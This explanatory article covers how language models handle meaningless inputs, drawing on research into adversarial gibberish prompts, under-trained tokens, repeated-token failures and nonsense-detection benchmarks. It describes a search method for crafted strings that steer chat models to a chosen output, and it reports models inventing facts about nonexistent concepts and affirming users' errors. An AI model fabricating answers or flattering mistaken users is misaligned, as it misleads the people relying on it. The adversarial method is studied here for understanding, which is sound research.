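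Training on meaningless inputs worked much better. On the sentence-pair task, they compared three ways of rejecting such inputs:

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Meaningless inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reject answers below a confidence threshold | 83.4% | 58.0% |
| Entropy training, then a threshold | 86.1% | 89.2% |
| Extra "invalid" class | 85.4% | 97.1% |

Each method reduced accuracy somewhat from the ordinary model's 87.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues described the extra class as the traditional defence against nonsensical inputs. Training on one kind of scrambling could also help with others, so the models learned more than how to spot a single trick. The ordinary model lacked training on what to do with invalid text, which label smoothing and similar methods don't provide.

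### Why a generative model always has a next token

A generative language model can decline to answer without an extra class, because it can generate "That question makes no sense" like any other text. But it will do so only if training has made those words a likely continuation. Next-token probabilities always add up to one, so a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and no information about what comes next could at best spread the probability evenly, giving each token about 0.003%, and the program would still draw one. Even an empty reply requires the model to give a high probability to the end-of-text token.

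A model's uncertainty about how to begin an answer can also disappear within a few words. Once the program has sampled the opening of an ordinary answer, the rest of that answer becomes the likely continuation. The reply may therefore read as confident even if the model gave its opening words a low probability.

Like a classifier, a generative model can ignore how improbable its input is. It can estimate the probability $P(x)$ of a prompt $x$ as it processes it, because it can predict each token from the ones before. But its reply $y$ depends only on $P(y \mid x)$, and a tiny $P(x)$ doesn't lead to a more cautious reply unless the model has learned to be cautious about improbable prompts.

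### Gibberish that produces fluent text

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, showed that improbable prompts can produce very predictable replies. They used an automatic search to find strings of seemingly random tokens that made Llama 2 and Vicuna chat models, both from 2023, produce a chosen text. The search succeeded for 30–71% of texts taken from the openings of encyclopedia articles, depending on the model.

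For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average loss per token was 11.73 on the crafted strings, 11.56 on random strings and 4.10 on ordinary prompts. At those rates, the model would give a crafted 20-token string a probability of about $10^{-102}$ and an ordinary one about $10^{-36}$. Yet the model was more likely to produce the encyclopedia sentences after a crafted string than after a direct request to repeat them. The loss on those sentences was 0.60 per token after a crafted string and 1.9 after the request, or typical token probabilities of 55% and 15%. In the Vicuna models, the direct request worked better.

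The models typically replied to completely random strings by saying that the question made no sense. The crafted strings were just as improbable, so improbability alone can't have triggered that reply. In the 2014 noise test, by contrast, almost any random image got a confident answer. Chat training seems to have taught these models to reject random text, but not text that a search had tuned to them.

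The crafted strings also carried some information. Strings aimed at encyclopedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", although that word never appeared in the sentences. When the target was a string of random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. The crafted strings apparently steered the models towards text that was already probable for the models, and gave far less control over improbable text.

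Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful strings fail. If a string worked by adding up many small, independent effects, losing one token would usually weaken it only slightly, so this fragility suggests that the tokens worked in combination, which is nonlinear behaviour. But Cherepanova and Zou counted a success only when the model reproduced the target exactly, so even a slight weakening could turn a success into a failure. Although these strings look like nonsense to people, they are closer to adversarial examples, because they were found by searching for the model's particular weaknesses.

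### Tokens that training barely reached

Models fail on some inputs because they never learned what those inputs mean. GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", and some later models that reuse the vocabulary cannot reliably repeat that word. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build the tokeniser before training the model, often from different text. A string common in the tokeniser's text gets its own token, even if it hardly occurs in the model's training text. In StarCoder2, a family of models for computer code, the paper traces several such tokens to a single document.

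The training data changes an input embedding only when its token appears. If the token never appears, the embedding stays at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. Weight decay multiplies the embedding by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, an unused embedding would shrink to 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps.

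The output side does change, because softmax compares every token in the vocabulary at every step. Training lowers the logit of any token that is not the right answer. If $h$ is the model's final vector and $p_j$ the probability of a wrong token $j$, each step moves that token's output vector $w_j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\, p_j\, h$$

A token that is never the right answer receives only such pushes. The output vectors of all unused tokens therefore drift in a similar direction, and the model learns to give these tokens very low logits.

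Land and Bartolo used these traces to find suspicious tokens, then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts designed to make the model repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Typically, 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary met this threshold.

| Model | Tokeniser | Under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 of 999 tested |
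| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's, with different training text | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training text | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's, with different training text | 178 of 993 |

The models differ in other ways too, but both pairs had many more under-trained tokens when developers reused the tokeniser with different text. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two models trained on the same text with different tokenisers. The tokeniser that filled the last tenth of its vocabulary with multi-word tokens left far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that kept adding pieces of words.

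Linear extrapolation does not explain this failure. It makes a model confident because its input is large, but unused embeddings are often unusually small, and the model is not necessarily confident. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), one detection method finds tokens with such embeddings by searching for inputs that make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible.

Regularisation can't fix the problem either, because shrinking an unused embedding through weight decay doesn't give it a meaning. Land and Bartolo note that how developers apply weight decay to unused tokens may affect how severe the failure is, but they knew of no systematic test of this in recent models. The cause is a gap in the model's training data, and the best remedy is to build the tokeniser from text that resembles that data.

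### One word repeated many times

Repetition can also turn a common word into nonsense. When users asked some models to repeat one word over and over, the models eventually drifted into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this to how a transformer treats the first token of a text.

In many models, later positions give the first token a large share of their attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and it seems to help models write fluently by absorbing a head's surplus attention. Yona and colleagues found that the first attention layer marks the token. One or two neurons in an early feed-forward layer then detect the mark and make the token's residual-stream vector very long, which leads later layers to attend to it heavily.

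The first token can attend only to itself, because a transformer of this kind cannot look ahead. In Llama 2, the first layer's heads prefer to attend to tokens different from the current one, so a position that attends to itself stands out as the first. A long run of one word produces nearly the same result. Suppose $k$ other tokens come before $n$ copies of a word, and each of those earlier tokens has an attention score that is higher by $\Delta$. Their combined share of the attention is

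$$\frac{k e^{\Delta}}{k e^{\Delta} + n}$$

With $k = 10$ and $\Delta = 2$, the share is 88% after 10 copies, 7% after 1,000 and 2% after 4,000. By then the last copy attends almost entirely to copies of itself, and averaging their identical vectors gives the same result as attending to a single copy. Yona and colleagues proved that, as $n$ grows, the last copy's vector in the whole transformer approaches the vector the word would have alone. The model therefore treats the repeated word as the start of a text.

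To test this, they switched off the neurons responsible in Llama 2, which significantly shortened the vectors of both the real first token and the repeated words. They found similar neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and a Mistral model. But some words never became attention sinks in Llama 2, and the details of the first layer differed between models. The mechanism also doesn't explain why the unrelated text is sometimes a passage from the training data.

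The very long vectors come from a few neurons that do the same on every ordinary text, so they are weak evidence of linear extrapolation. The failure comes from softmax, a nonlinear operation that shares out a fixed amount of attention and so dilutes the rest of the prompt. The proof holds for any trained weights, so ordinary regularisation would not remove the limitation, though different weights might delay its effects. Averaging the predictions of several models would probably help little if they all contained the same mechanism.

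### Whether current models object to meaningless questions

Most meaningless questions people might ask a chatbot are grammatical and use familiar words. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes "What is the weight of a square circle?" and "What color is sadness?" among the questions a model should decline. The second is less clearly meaningless, since a person might reasonably answer "blue".

Newer models object to nonsense more often, though the improvement has been uneven. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Towards the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time. These figures come from the benchmark described by Arena, which uses 13 techniques to produce plausible nonsense questions about software,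 finance, law, medicine and physics. The models that judge the replies agree about 80% of the time.

A model's score depends heavily on the questions. In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* reported results for the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model clearly objected to 34 of the 100 specialist questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On an earlier set of 55 general questions, it clearly objected to only 8 and accepted 27, about half.

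More capable models are not reliably better at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 leading models on questions that are unanswerable, underspecified or based on false premises, and found that making models larger helped little. Fine-tuning models to reason step by step lowered their rate of declining by 24% on average. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about plausible concepts that do not exist, so any information a model gives about them must be invented. All six models tested on the full benchmark had trouble declining consistently, and larger or reasoning models often declined less than smaller general ones.

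The way developers reward reasoning models may explain part of this. If training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. Such training favours answering every question, including those that have no answer. In AbstentionBench, clearly instructing models to decline when appropriate made them do so more often but did not solve the problem.

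Language models differ widely in how they respond to nonsense questions, which suggests that these failures depend on what developers trained the models to do when a question has no answer. Linear extrapolation explains the failures poorly, because the questions consist of ordinary words in ordinary sentences. Insufficient regularisation explains them equally poorly, because a smoother model would tend to answer a meaningless question much as it answers the sensible question it resembles.

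A model can object to a question without correcting the user's mistake. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied replies to questions that contained factual errors, which are easier to correct than nonsense. Some models objected, but often indirectly or while affirming part of the error, and this was more common in realistic use. In a study with crowd workers, the replies failed to prevent or correct misconceptions. A benchmark that only checks whether a reply contains an objection may therefore overstate how well the model handles the question.
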